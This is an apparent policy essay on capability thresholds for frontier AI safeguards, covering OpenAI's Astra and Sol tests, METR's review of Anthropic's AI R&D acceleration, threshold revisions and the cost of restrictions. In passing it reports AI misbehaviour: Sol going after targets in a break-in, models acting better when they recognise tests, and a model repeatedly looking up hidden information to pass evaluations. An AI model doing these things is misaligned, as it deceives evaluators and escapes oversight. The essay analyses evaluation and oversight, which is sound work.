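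Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's simulated tests it never went after the planted targets that Sol had tried to reach. If OpenAI had ranked the two by ability, it would have worried more about Astra, although Sol was more dangerous in this respect. The result calls for some caution, because OpenAI designed the test after the break-in, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Still, it is a reason to measure how models behave as well as what they can do, and the EU Code allows companies to include behavioural tendencies in their tiers.

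The objection rules out triggers based on what chatbot users can do. Almost any adult could hurt somebody with a kitchen knife, so such a trigger would apply to nearly all users. Triggers based on ability work better for models because dangerous abilities are still rare among them and a developer can examine each model closely.

The fearful state has the opposite problem, because it cannot test the rival's ability, which is what matters. It could instead track something it can see, such as the number of advanced chips in one data centre, and set a warning level well below what a dangerous system would need. That could bring the decision on an export ban forward from month 24 to month 6, when the ban would still work. It would also produce more false alarms, since an ordinary commercial project may use as many chips.

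A model's abilities set an upper limit on the risk it poses, at least for harms that depend on its help. They are therefore a sensible basis for safeguards that a developer applies to its own product. But they are a weak reason to harm people, and nobody should bomb a laboratory because a model inside it could be misused.

### When the tests stop working

A trigger depends on tests of what a model can do, and the best tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic's most useful task-based tests of research ability have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues likewise reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities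 that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models can also distort results by cheating. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly looked up hidden information that could help it complete its tests.

Anthropic's research threshold is an example of a trigger that is hard to measure. The company would count it as crossed if AI progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

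The estimate is just under two, and the interval extends well above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already seemed to have been crossed, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

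Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Staff impressions do not help much, since employees using the strongest internal model guessed they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while overall progress had only about doubled.

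A developer can handle this kind of doubt by deciding in advance who has the burden of proof. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical as long as it could not rule out that rating. Under the same rule, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper bound of 2.8 would count as crossing the threshold, and Anthropic would have to apply the safeguards while the argument continued. The rule produces more false alarms, but here a false alarm mostly means extra logging, security work and outside review.

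Evaluators are scarce as well. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers. If all the state and federal proposals for outside testing became law, many would depend on the same few evaluators.

### Who may move the line

Companies can rewrite their own thresholds, and Anthropic has done so often. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint that prompted more testing but no new safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next security level to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level had to stop. In July 2026 it revised the research threshold, a week before the date at which METR judged its models.

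The July revision settled whether the threshold counts cases where AI keeps progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic decided that it does not, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating. This reading is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic benefits from that change.

Other revisions have made the policies stricter. Anthropic added the research threshold in 2024, and OpenAI extended strict safeguards into training after the July break-in. Thresholds written in 2023 described abilities that nobody had yet seen, so a policy that could never change would have become outdated. Dario Amodei similarly defends the February rewrite as needed flexibility.

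Companies could keep most of that flexibility if they applied looser thresholds only to models whose training began after they published the change, and stricter thresholds immediately. Anthropic already publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and lists the differences. But its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose the changes, and its own board approves them. Regulators who check tiers under the EU Code could offer a more independent view.

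A fixed capability threshold is also no use if the safeguard it triggers fails. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The trigger had worked, but the protection it required was incomplete during that time.

### The price of holding back useful models

Many dangerous abilities are also useful. The skill that lets Astra attack a bank's network also lets the bank find its own weak points. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. The monitors can also interrupt harmless tasks unrelated to hacking, especially long ones.

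Biologists have the same complaint about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei accepts that filters strict enough to catch nearly every attempt at a weapon also block a good deal of ordinary research. He says that competitors advertise their looser rules to the customers Anthropic annoys. If those customers leave for a model with similar abilities and weaker filters, Anthropic loses business with little benefit to the public.

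Delay can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work until their general release in June. Amodei argues that many companies secured their systems in those months, though Anthropic lost much of its lead. He has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. A four-month head start for defenders covers much of the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

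Restricting a model's dangerous ability does less damage than withholding the whole model. OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. The company then has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can easily prove that it is one, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find that harder, even though an attacker could do as much damage through the software as through the bank.
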